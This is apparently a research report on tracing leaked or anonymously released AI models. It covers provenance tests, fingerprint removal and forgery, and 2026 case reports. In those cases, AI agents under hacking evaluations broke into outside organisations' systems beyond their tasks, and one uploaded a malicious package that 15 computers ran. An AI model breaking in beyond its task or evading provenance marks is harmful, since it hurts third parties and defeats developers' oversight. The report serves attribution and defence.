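Answers about invented attacks may not predict how people respond to real ones. A poll about SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers used to get into American government and corporate networks, offers a partial check. The United States blamed Russia for the hack. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42% of respondents preferred retaliation by cyber or physical attack, 42% sanctions, 9% a public denunciation and 6% no response. When the question was about an invented physical attack in which agents working for Russia stole personal data, more than two thirds preferred to strike back. People may be less aggressive about real attacks or less aggressive about cyberattacks, and it is impossible to tell which from this comparison.

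Most of the respondents were also members of the public, who do not decide whether to retaliate. Kreps and Das argue that the public's views still matter because elected leaders take them into account, especially on new issues where experts disagree. Officials, however, see secret evidence and bear the consequences of a mistake. The cadets are closer to that position, but junior officers do not choose national strategy either. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a Naval War College war game in which officers were cautious about using cyber operations because they feared retaliation. This does not show how officers act when they are unsure who the opponent is.

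Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) surveyed several countries in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, but Hedgecock and Sukin cite them for the finding that people support retaliation after cyberattacks with casualties. That finding is about the harm done rather than uncertainty about the attacker. *Denying the Obvious* suggests that denials might matter less in militarily weaker countries, because people there may consider escalation too damaging to their own country even when the attacker admits responsibility.

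None of these scenarios involves a dangerous AI model or a hidden training project. They mostly concern military force, sanctions and cyberattacks between states, but a government could also fine an AI developer, revoke its licence or cut off its supply of chips. People might accept these milder penalties when they are less certain who is responsible. They might also be more reluctant to punish a company in their own country, as they are to punish allies.

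The scenarios also tend to have a single suspect, so they don't show how people would respond to several. Researchers could tell respondents that investigators are 40% sure laboratory A released a model, 35% sure laboratory B did, and have no suspect for the remaining 25%. They could then ask whether to punish A, both laboratories or neither, and vary which laboratory is foreign. The answers would help to show whether a threshold protects each laboratory when the evidence is divided, or whether the public would support punishing the one it liked least.

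## Controlled tests of tracing a model to its origin

The survey experiments told respondents how sure investigators were. If an unsigned AI model appeared online, investigators' confidence would depend partly on provenance tests. Researchers can measure how well these tests work by running them on models whose ancestry is public. Comparing weights or outputs can show that one model descends from another, and so can a fingerprint that the base developer planted before release, but neither method can show who fine-tuned or uploaded the result. If a developer gives each recipient a slightly different copy of a model, investigators can trace a leaked file to one recipient's copy, but they still can't tell from the file who leaked it.

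### Comparing weights

Training a new model starts from random numbers, whereas fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them only a little. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether two sets of weights have a common origin.

Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two models started from separate random numbers. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order makes no difference to what the model does. Two models that started separately should therefore be no more alike with their units in the original order than in any other order. In the simplest version of the test, an investigator takes three steps:

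1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights. This is the test statistic.
2. Make 99 copies of the first model, shuffle the units of each copy at random, and measure the distance from each copy to the second model.
3. Count how many of the 100 versions, including the original, are at least as close to the second model as the original is. Dividing this number by 100 gives the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true, the original order is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has only a 1% chance of coming first. If the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, the units line up only in the original order, which therefore comes first and gives a p-value of 0.01. Zhu and colleagues report this value for four derivatives of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and p-values between 0.26 and 0.98 for four models with separate origins.

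With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the pairs follow the original order. With this version, the derivatives' p-values were below 10^-300. One derivative was Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the original amount.

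Shared training data does not seem to cause false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the data order, and the test found no relationship between them. If two laboratories train models separately on the same public text, the test should therefore not indicate that one model was derived from the other.

A match does not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. The test gives exact p-values only if the two models have the same design and nobody has altered the weights to escape detection. A more robust version works across different designs and after some deliberate changes, but its p-values are approximate. It still separated every related pair from the unrelated ones, and it identified which layers of one Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

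### Comparing outputs

Investigators often can't obtain a suspect model's weights because it runs on someone else's servers, but they may still be able to send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) choose short random prompts with no obvious continuation and record the next token that each model produces. A famous quotation with the last word missing would be useless because almost any model would complete it correctly. The test statistic is the share of prompts on which the suspect and the possible parent produce the same token.

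Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also compare the suspect with control models, which have similar abilities to the possible parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. They infer descent only if they can reject this hypothesis for every control.

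Suppose the suspect agrees with laboratory A's model on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,200. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. If the suspect agreed with A's model on only 1,230, the p-value for that comparison would be about 0.2, and the test would not indicate descent.

The result depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the reported matches were correct in a benchmark of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct in a more varied benchmark. Two medical models, for example, may often agree because they share a subject, and comparing them with general-purpose models would not reveal this. In the varied benchmark, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reported matches that were correct from 95% to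 92%. With more prompts, the test also picks up weaker similarities that have nothing to do with descent.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the controls with the base developer's record of its training. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models tend to remember later examples better than earlier ones. The investigator measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of these examples, then checks whether later ones tend to score higher. A model unconnected to the training run cannot reflect its random order, even if it learned from the same data. The correlation between an example's position and its score is typically tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear with enough examples.

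This method also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a popular research model, whose developers had probably trained it on a different version of the data than they had documented. The method failed mainly on damaged models. Among derivatives of the Pythia research models, the three with the weakest results had become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text.

However, the method needs the base developer's cooperation. A developer that wanted to avoid being linked to a dangerous derivative could withhold its training record, or supply a false one that made an innocent model look like a copy. A government might therefore want developers to deposit these records before any dispute arises. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

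When investigators have only text, such as a series of scam messages, one version of the method can work but needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to retrain copies of its model on reshuffled data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this second version mostly on very small models, and it lost power once the fine-tuning data reached about 1% of the original training data.

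| Test | What the investigator needs | Models tested | Derivatives found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | 21 models, forming 210 pairs | All 69 related pairs | About as many as the chosen threshold allows, judging by 141 unrelated pairs |
| Comparison of outputs | Answers to 3,000 prompts, and suitable controls | More than 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
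| Training order | The training record, and prompts totalling 100,000 to 5 million tokens | More than 40 derivatives | All but six, at a threshold of 10^-8 | As many as the threshold allows, if the developer shuffled its data |

These results come mostly from ordinary derivatives, whose makers were not trying to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to later work.

### False matches in a large search

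A test with a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few of the models tested are derivatives. Suppose an investigator tests 1,010 models from a download site, ten of which derive from laboratory A's model. With a 1% false-positive rate, the test will wrongly flag about ten of the 1,000 unrelated models. If it also finds nine of the ten derivatives, only about 47% of the 19 or so matches will be correct. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean a 99% chance that a model is a derivative.

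Nikolić and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of derivatives, so a smaller share of matches would probably be correct on a site where derivatives of the model in question are rare. Their test also allows a 5% risk of a false match for each suspect model, which could mean about 50 false matches among 1,000 unrelated models.

A stricter threshold greatly reduces this problem. At 10^-8, a search of 1,000 unrelated models would produce 0.00001 false matches on average. But this figure covers only coincidental matches, and a mislabelled file or an inaccurate training record can also mislead an investigator. Large searches also take a lot of computation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mapping the ancestry of all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current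 methods, while users may upload thousands of new models a day.

### From the parent model to the culprit

Even a certain match may do little to identify who is responsible. Suppose laboratories A, B and C are equally active, and a dangerous model definitely descends from A's weights. If A has published those weights and the three laboratories build all their models on them, the chance that A is responsible is still one in three.

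If B and C use A's weights for only 30% of their releases, while A always uses its own, the chance that A is responsible rises to 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 63%. The match would identify A as the only suspect only if nobody else had the weights. Similarly, the test by Zhu and colleagues links Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2, but this is no reason to think Meta leaked it.

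### Planted fingerprints

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint before release. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on secret key-response pairs. The developer can later send the keys to a suspect model and check whether it gives the secret responses, without needing access to its weights.

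Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each secret response by accident. If these chances are independent, the chance of it giving five correct responses out of five is one in ten billion. Some schemes are less reliable. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an earlier method's fingerprints appeared in unmarked models up to 42% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how well fingerprints survive fine-tuning. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) reports that after two rounds of fine-tuning, a fingerprinted Llama 3 model still gave a secret response within two or three attempts. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning entirely erased Chain & Hash fingerprints. This may be partly because the earlier test let the developer adapt the format of its prompts to the fine-tuned model. KinGuard's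 fingerprints did better than those of the other schemes in its tests, but new schemes often do best in tests by their inventors, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Merging a fingerprinted model with an unmarked one can weaken the fingerprint. In *FPEdit* (2025), fewer fingerprints survived as the unmarked model's share of the mixture increased, although KinGuard's survived nearly every time. The effect of compression depends on the method. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, did little damage to the fingerprints in *FPEdit* or *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026). Pruning, which removes parts of the model, can do more damage. *CTCC* (2025) found that one scheme was fairly stable after merging and fine-tuning but did poorly after pruning.

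Some fingerprints are a faint pattern spread across many answers rather than a few secret responses. The one in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) remained detectable after fine-tuning, quantization and pruning, but checking for it took about 1,000 queries.

Natural fingerprints, which a developer doesn't have to plant, can also fade. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning weakened some fingerprints based on weights, but its own method still gave a nearly perfect match. In *SELF* (2025), heavy pruning made Llama 2 worse at predicting text than a much older type of model before the pruning hid its connection to the original. A model disguised this way would therefore be of little use.

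Casper and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure how well marks survive several changes in a row, such as merging followed by distillation. They also found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation for the ten most downloaded open-weight language models released by different organisations in 2025, although some developers may use such methods without saying so.

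### Distillation

Distillation can transfer a teacher model's abilities to a student model without leaving a match in their weights, because the student can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore count such a student as independent of its teacher. A negative result from their test does not rule out distillation.

Identifying the teacher requires different methods. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that some existing methods need an earlier version of the student or additional training experiments, which investigators may not be able to obtain or afford. It proposes a method that uses only text from the student and the possible teachers.

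Even researchers running controlled tests can struggle to establish which models a student learned from. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), most leading models may already have learned from each other's outputs. To reduce this problem, its experiments mainly paired teachers and students from different American organisations, because legal restrictions limit distillation between those companies. If a student learned from a model that had itself learned from developer A's model, investigators could find signs of A's model in the student even though the student's developer had never used it.

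A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, can also pass from teacher to student. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes experiments with two watermarked teachers, each of which generated 40,000 texts to train a student. The test detected the watermark in 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's. For control students trained by unwatermarked teachers, the figures were 1.4% and 1.3%. These rates are for single texts, so an investigator would want to examine many texts before accusing anyone. The teacher's developer has to add the watermark before the copying happens, but it may find other signs of distillation in its account records.

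### Removing and forging fingerprints

A determined opponent can defeat many fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. A fingerprint's survival after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it will survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

More generally, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a company running a model can make it pass any output-based test whose prompts the company recognises. Investigators can keep some prompts secret, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. Planted fingerprints have a similar drawback, because a developer that reveals a key to prove its case lets others block that key. The tests by Zhu and colleagues and Kuditipudi and colleagues don't depend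 on a secret method, so they may be better for convincing allies or the public.

Besides removing a fingerprint to hide a model's origin, an attacker could forge one so that the model is misidentified. *SELF* considers an attacker who alters a derivative so that it resembles an unrelated model. A culprit could do this to frame a rival, although it might be simpler to build on the rival's open weights, if there are any. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that existing fingerprinting methods were vulnerable to false claims, in which a developer claims ownership of a model that someone else trained independently. A laboratory could use such a claim to accuse a competitor of theft.

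*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* proposes that developers register their fingerprints with a third party, so that nobody can invent one after seeing the suspect model. But *FIT-Print* describes how a dishonest developer can still make false claims by registering a fingerprint that later models will also match. A registrar could reduce this risk by testing each new fingerprint on many unrelated models.

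### A different copy for each recipient

A developer that shares its weights with only a few hosts or partners can hide a different code in each copy and record who received it. If the model leaks, the developer reads the code in the leaked copy and looks up the recipient. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* suggests using a different set of secret keys and responses for each host.

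A single mark shared by all the copies would show that a leaked model came from the group holding them, but not which member it came from. *EmbTracker* (2026) explains this for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. A tracing system should identify the member whose copy leaked, and name nobody if the model came from outside the group.

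If a mark is damaged, a leaked model can be traced to the wrong recipient. Suppose a developer uses three marks, each either present (1) or absent (0), and gives one recipient the code 101 and another 001. If the first recipient leaks its copy and fine-tuning erases the first mark, the leaked model will carry the second recipient's code. The developer can reduce this risk by using longer codes that differ from one another in many places.

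Recipients may also combine their copies to obscure the codes. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) identified the sources of leaks using codes designed to withstand this. They tested classifiers, which sort data into categories, rather than language models. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks were not enough when recipients worked together, and that a method designed for such cooperation did better. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) points out that one actor might also pose as several recipients. The developer therefore has to check who its recipients are as well as mark their copies.

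Even an undamaged code identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If a host's copy appears online, the leaker could be one of its employees, an intruder, or someone at the developer with access to every copy. An intruder who wanted to frame a particular host would only need to steal that host's copy. The method also doesn't help with an ordinary open-weight release, because everyone downloads the same file.

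## Case reports of leaked weights and unsigned releases

When a real model leaks or is released anonymously, investigators have no known origin to check their conclusions against, unlike researchers in controlled tests. In four cases between 2023 and 2026, the public learned who was responsible mainly from the people involved, if it learned at all.

| Case | Suspects | What identified the source | Time until then | What publicly followed for the source |
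|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, leaked in 2023 | An approved researcher or a Meta employee | Possibly a personal download link left among the files | No public identification | Nothing |
| Miqu, posted in January 2024 | Mistral, one of its employees or a customer | A statement by Mistral's chief executive | A few days | Mild public teasing |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anyone at about 50 organisations, or a contractor | An anonymous source who spoke to Bloomberg | Two weeks | An investigation by Anthropic |
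| Hunter Alpha, March 2026 | DeepSeek | An announcement by Xiaomi | One week | Publicity and heavy use |

### LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Within days, a user called "llamanon" posted two of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files were in a torrent, which users download from one another rather than from a central host. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

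The leaked model was known to be Meta's LLaMA, so the only question was who had posted it. Some people suspected a Meta employee, but the torrent contained a strong clue, the personal download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. An independent AI researcher known as shawwn found the link and thought Meta could look it up in its list of recipients, although he was guessing at how Meta kept its records. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the clue as a unique code intended for tracking down leakers.

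A match would have identified the recipient, who might not have been the leaker, as with a coded copy of the weights. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly. It may have traced the leaker and handled it privately, or it may not have tried to trace them.

shawwn had used the link to download the models straight from Meta's servers and told other people how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours, but this did little to contain the leak. shawwn then spent about 90 minutes putting a copy on another company's servers, and he assumes thousands of people downloaded it from there.

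Meta had more success against people who redistributed the model openly, and it could act against them without knowing who had leaked the weights. On 20 March 2023, it sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a page where shawwn offered a download script (Meta, 2023). Meta's agent also asked GitHub to take action against the account holder. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages in the network of copies, although the agent had reviewed only a sample of them and believed that all or most infringed Meta's rights equally.

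Meta was the easiest party to find. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to its chief executive that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the model's spread, but not who had leaked it. They also put "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

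### Miqu

In January 2024, outsiders also suspected a developer of wanting its model to leak. Around January 28, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan post linked to it the same day. VentureBeat reports that the model used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. One researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

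These clues suggested who had trained the model but not who had uploaded it. Some people suspected Mistral itself, which had first released its latest model as a torrent, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, announced that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The test by Zhu and colleagues later supported the link to Llama 2, but the rest of his account depends on his word. He had some reason to blame someone outside the company, though nothing in these reports contradicts him.

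Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, but he didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different one or whether Mistral had used it to find the customer. Mistral would have needed other evidence, such as an admission or the customer's own records, to identify the employee. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the leaker had defeated the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantized.

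Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Instead, Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and commenters praised his good humour. He named neither the employee nor the customer. The employee may have lost their job, but other potential leakers saw only that the developer made a joke and the files stayed up.

Mistral's relaxed response didn't prove that it had wanted the leak. The model was old and may not have been worth a legal fight, and copies were already circulating. Still, if a rule punished developers more heavily for publishing a dangerous model than for losing one, a developer could stage a leak and blame a customer. Investigators would have to establish the developer's intentions as well as how the file got out.

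### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, which kept the list of suspects short. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview much more widely. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold the model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find flaws in important software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. They could use the running model but did not have a copy of its weights.

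The organisations in Project Glasswing were obvious suspects. The project had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said that it had extended access to over 40 other organisations. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, estimated that thousands of people probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

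If 50 organisations were equally likely to be the source, each would have a 2% chance of being responsible. If each had 40 authorised users, there would be 2,000 individual suspects, and conclusively identifying the organisation would still leave 40. Outsiders could not have named all 50 organisations. Tech Brew (2026) notes that there was no full public list, and that the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks reportedly had no access.

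The access came through a contractor, so even a complete list of clients would not have included the culprit. According to the Bloomberg account quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, Bloomberg's source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group guessed the new model's web address from the format of earlier addresses, which a data breach had exposed at Mercor, a company that works with several AI developers. An investigator who considered only Glasswing members would have made the same mistake as the government in the earlier example that did not know about laboratory D.

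The group avoided prompts about cybersecurity and gave Mythos tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice. This may have worked. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests but does not prove that it had not already found the intruders. If so, Anthropic failed to detect them for two weeks, and attribution became a problem only when someone talked to a journalist.

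Since Mythos was running on servers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, the companies' logs could have helped identify the group once they knew what to look for. Anthropic could also cut the group off, which Meta could not do to people who already had LLaMA. But several people seem to have relied on one contractor's access, so the logs might have led to a single account without revealing everyone who used it.

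Bloomberg withheld the names of its source and the company that had provided the access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no sign that the breach went beyond its vendor's systems. Anthropic received most of the public criticism. At the time, it was suing the Defense Department for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web expected the incident to help officials who argued that Anthropic could not control access to its models.

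In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was extending the scheme to about 150 more organisations. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over a year. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. The expansion would therefore make breaches more common and quadruple the number of suspects for each one. Good logs could offset the longer list of suspects, because each organisation has its own accounts, but they would not make breaches rarer.

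Lindner went further and told Fortune that if a random Discord forum had obtained access, China already had. He offered no evidence, and was reasoning from China's capabilities, much as American officials had reasoned from Iraq's motives in 1998. A government that acted on such reasoning could be responding to a false alarm.

### Hunter Alpha

Unlike the users of Mythos, who wanted to stay hidden, the developer of an anonymous model may intend to claim it later. Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' queries to dozens of AI models. OpenRouter did not name the developer and later called it a "stealth model". Many observers thought it was an early version of V4, DeepSeek's next model. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) described their reasons just before the developer's identity became known.

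| Clue | Why it suggested DeepSeek | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot called itself a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese | DeepSeek is a Chinese company | So are many of its competitors |
| It said that its training data ended in May 2025 | DeepSeek's own chatbot reported the same date | Two developers can stop collecting data at the same time, and chatbots can be wrong about themselves |
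| It had a trillion parameters and could process a million tokens at once | Chinese media expected similar figures for V4 | DeepSeek had not released V4, and other companies could build a model of that size |
| Its style of reasoning | One engineer called this "probably the strongest signal" because it is hard to disguise | Developers can share methods and staff |

On 18 March, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, said Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The Standard reports that the head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, used to work at DeepSeek and saw R1's development first-hand. She may have brought some of DeepSeek's methods with her, which would help explain a similar style of reasoning, but this is a guess.

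Having several clues may also have made observers too confident. Suppose five companies, including DeepSeek, are equally likely to have made the model, so DeepSeek starts with a probability of 20%. Suppose also that each of three clues is three times as likely if DeepSeek made the model than if another company did. If the clues are independent, the odds that DeepSeek made it rise from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of about 87%. If all three have the same cause, they count as only one clue, and the odds rise to 3:4, or about 43%. For instance, Hunter Alpha's large size and long memory might both have reflected a decision to build a model for AI agents, as many companies were doing at the time.

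Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, came closer to the truth. He concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4 because its design and handling of tokens differed from those of DeepSeek's existing models. His method could have failed too, since DeepSeek might have changed both in a new model. It also could not show that Xiaomi had made Hunter Alpha.

Hunter Alpha was probably anonymous only to the public. OpenRouter had to send users' queries to someone's servers, so it presumably knew who supplied the model. The model's page also carried a notice that the provider logged users' prompts. A government that could demand OpenRouter's records might have identified the supplier within a day, without analysing the model. It would have had more trouble if the developer had used a front company or posted the weights for anyone to download.

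Releasing Hunter Alpha anonymously did Xiaomi no visible harm. The model had processed more than 160 billion tokens by its first Sunday. Xiaomi's team said that by the time the company claimed the model, the total had passed a trillion and the model had topped OpenRouter's rankings. Developers use anonymous launches to get feedback that their reputation doesn't influence. A month earlier, an anonymous model called Pony Alpha had appeared on OpenRouter, and after five days the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system.

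The mistake also seems not to have harmed DeepSeek, since people admired the model. If Hunter Alpha had turned out to be dangerous, DeepSeek might have faced a week of accusations over a model it had not made, and Xiaomi would have had good reason to stay silent.

### Disputes over a model's parent

In the Pangu and Composer 2 cases, the company offering the model was known, and the dispute was about which existing model it had built on. In 2025, critics claimed that Huawei had derived a Pangu model from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, which Huawei denied. In 2026, reports said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

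An accusation and a denial do not settle whether one model was derived from another. If both models' weights are public, outsiders can run a provenance test on them. Otherwise, they have to compare outputs, look for clues in the software around the model, or wait for an admission.

The parties may also disagree about what "derived from" means. A company that distilled another developer's model could truthfully say it had not copied the weights. Even proof of copying might not show wrongdoing, because many open-weight licences allow companies to build on a model. The remaining complaint might then be about missing credit or a breach of the licence's conditions.

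These disputes show that a government tracing a dangerous model cannot rely on the company name on a product to identify everyone who contributed to it. Customers who knew only the brand might not think to ask the base model's developer for help, even though that developer might be best able to explain how the model behaves.

### Which cases become public

The public record probably over-represents cases in which someone admitted responsibility. Xiaomi and Zhipu wanted credit for popular models, and Mensch could clear his company of suspicion by blaming a customer's employee. A laboratory that expected sanctions would have no such reason to come forward. Models that nobody claims may also get less coverage once people lose interest in them.

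Suppose developers release 100 models anonymously. The makers of 60 are running harmless tests and later claim their models. The makers of the other 40 would face punishment if identified, and investigators identify 10 of them. The threat of punishment is aimed at this second group, whose chance of being identified is only 25%, even though the public knows the source of 70 of the 100 models.

Thefts are even less likely to become public than anonymous releases. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because the leakers posted the files publicly. A government that stole weights for its own use would keep quiet about it, and a developer that discovered the theft might do the same to protect its reputation or its investigation. The number of publicly confirmed thefts is therefore a poor estimate of the actual number.

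## Case reports of intrusions by AI agents

An intrusion has a victim who may notice it and look for the culprit, whereas a stolen or anonymous model may circulate without harming anyone. In 2026, agents from several AI developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. At least two victims did not notice the intrusions. Another, Hugging Face, noticed the attack but could not tell whose agents were responsible.

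### The Hugging Face intrusion

Agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company still did not know which model was behind the agents, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". (A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards.) The agents were in fact running on OpenAI's own models, at least one of them unreleased, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself to measure what the models could do. Like the government that did not know about laboratory D, Hugging Face was considering possibilities that did not include the real one.

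OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' work either. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but they did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

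*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July.

Other accounts differ on some details. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until 20 July. An unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* counted three OpenAI models, but OpenAI later reported two. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew, and when, comes from OpenAI, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

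Tracing the attack to its immediate source would have led to the wrong party, because the agents had launched it from an application that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer told Nolan that its platform "was not compromised in any way". Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face amended its own account on 29 July to make the same point.

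*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which clears the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. The launch point helped the investigation in one respect, because Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the attack.

### Other intrusions during tests

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, and further cases followed.

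| Developer and victims | Date of act (2026) | When the developer knew | Public disclosure | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July, including the preparations | 20 July | 16 July (the attack) and 21 July (the culprit) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: one company | Before 5 August | By 5 August | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
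| Google: three companies | May | By early October | By early October | Google confirmed it |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which (about one in 23,500) had ended in break-ins. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two when it published its findings. Neither had noticed the intrusion. In those two cases, the developer responsible was the first to discover the intrusion, so detection and attribution happened at the same time.

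In one case, Anthropic's model Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 computers ran it. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. But Claude had opened its account with an address from a free email provider, and that address probably would not have led anyone to Anthropic.

Anthropic later searched a much larger set of transcripts and found four incidents in total. This count excludes another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so outsiders have to trust both Anthropic's records and Claude's review of them, unless independent reviewers can examine the transcripts too.

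According to Fortune (2026), the technology news site The Information first reported Meta's case, and Meta then confirmed it. Google's confirmation, which Willison (2026) noted, came months after the intrusions. This doesn't prove that either company meant to keep quiet, since each may still have been investigating or warning the victims. Disclosure dates are a poor guide to how quickly developers discovered what their agents had done.

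### The developers and their contractor

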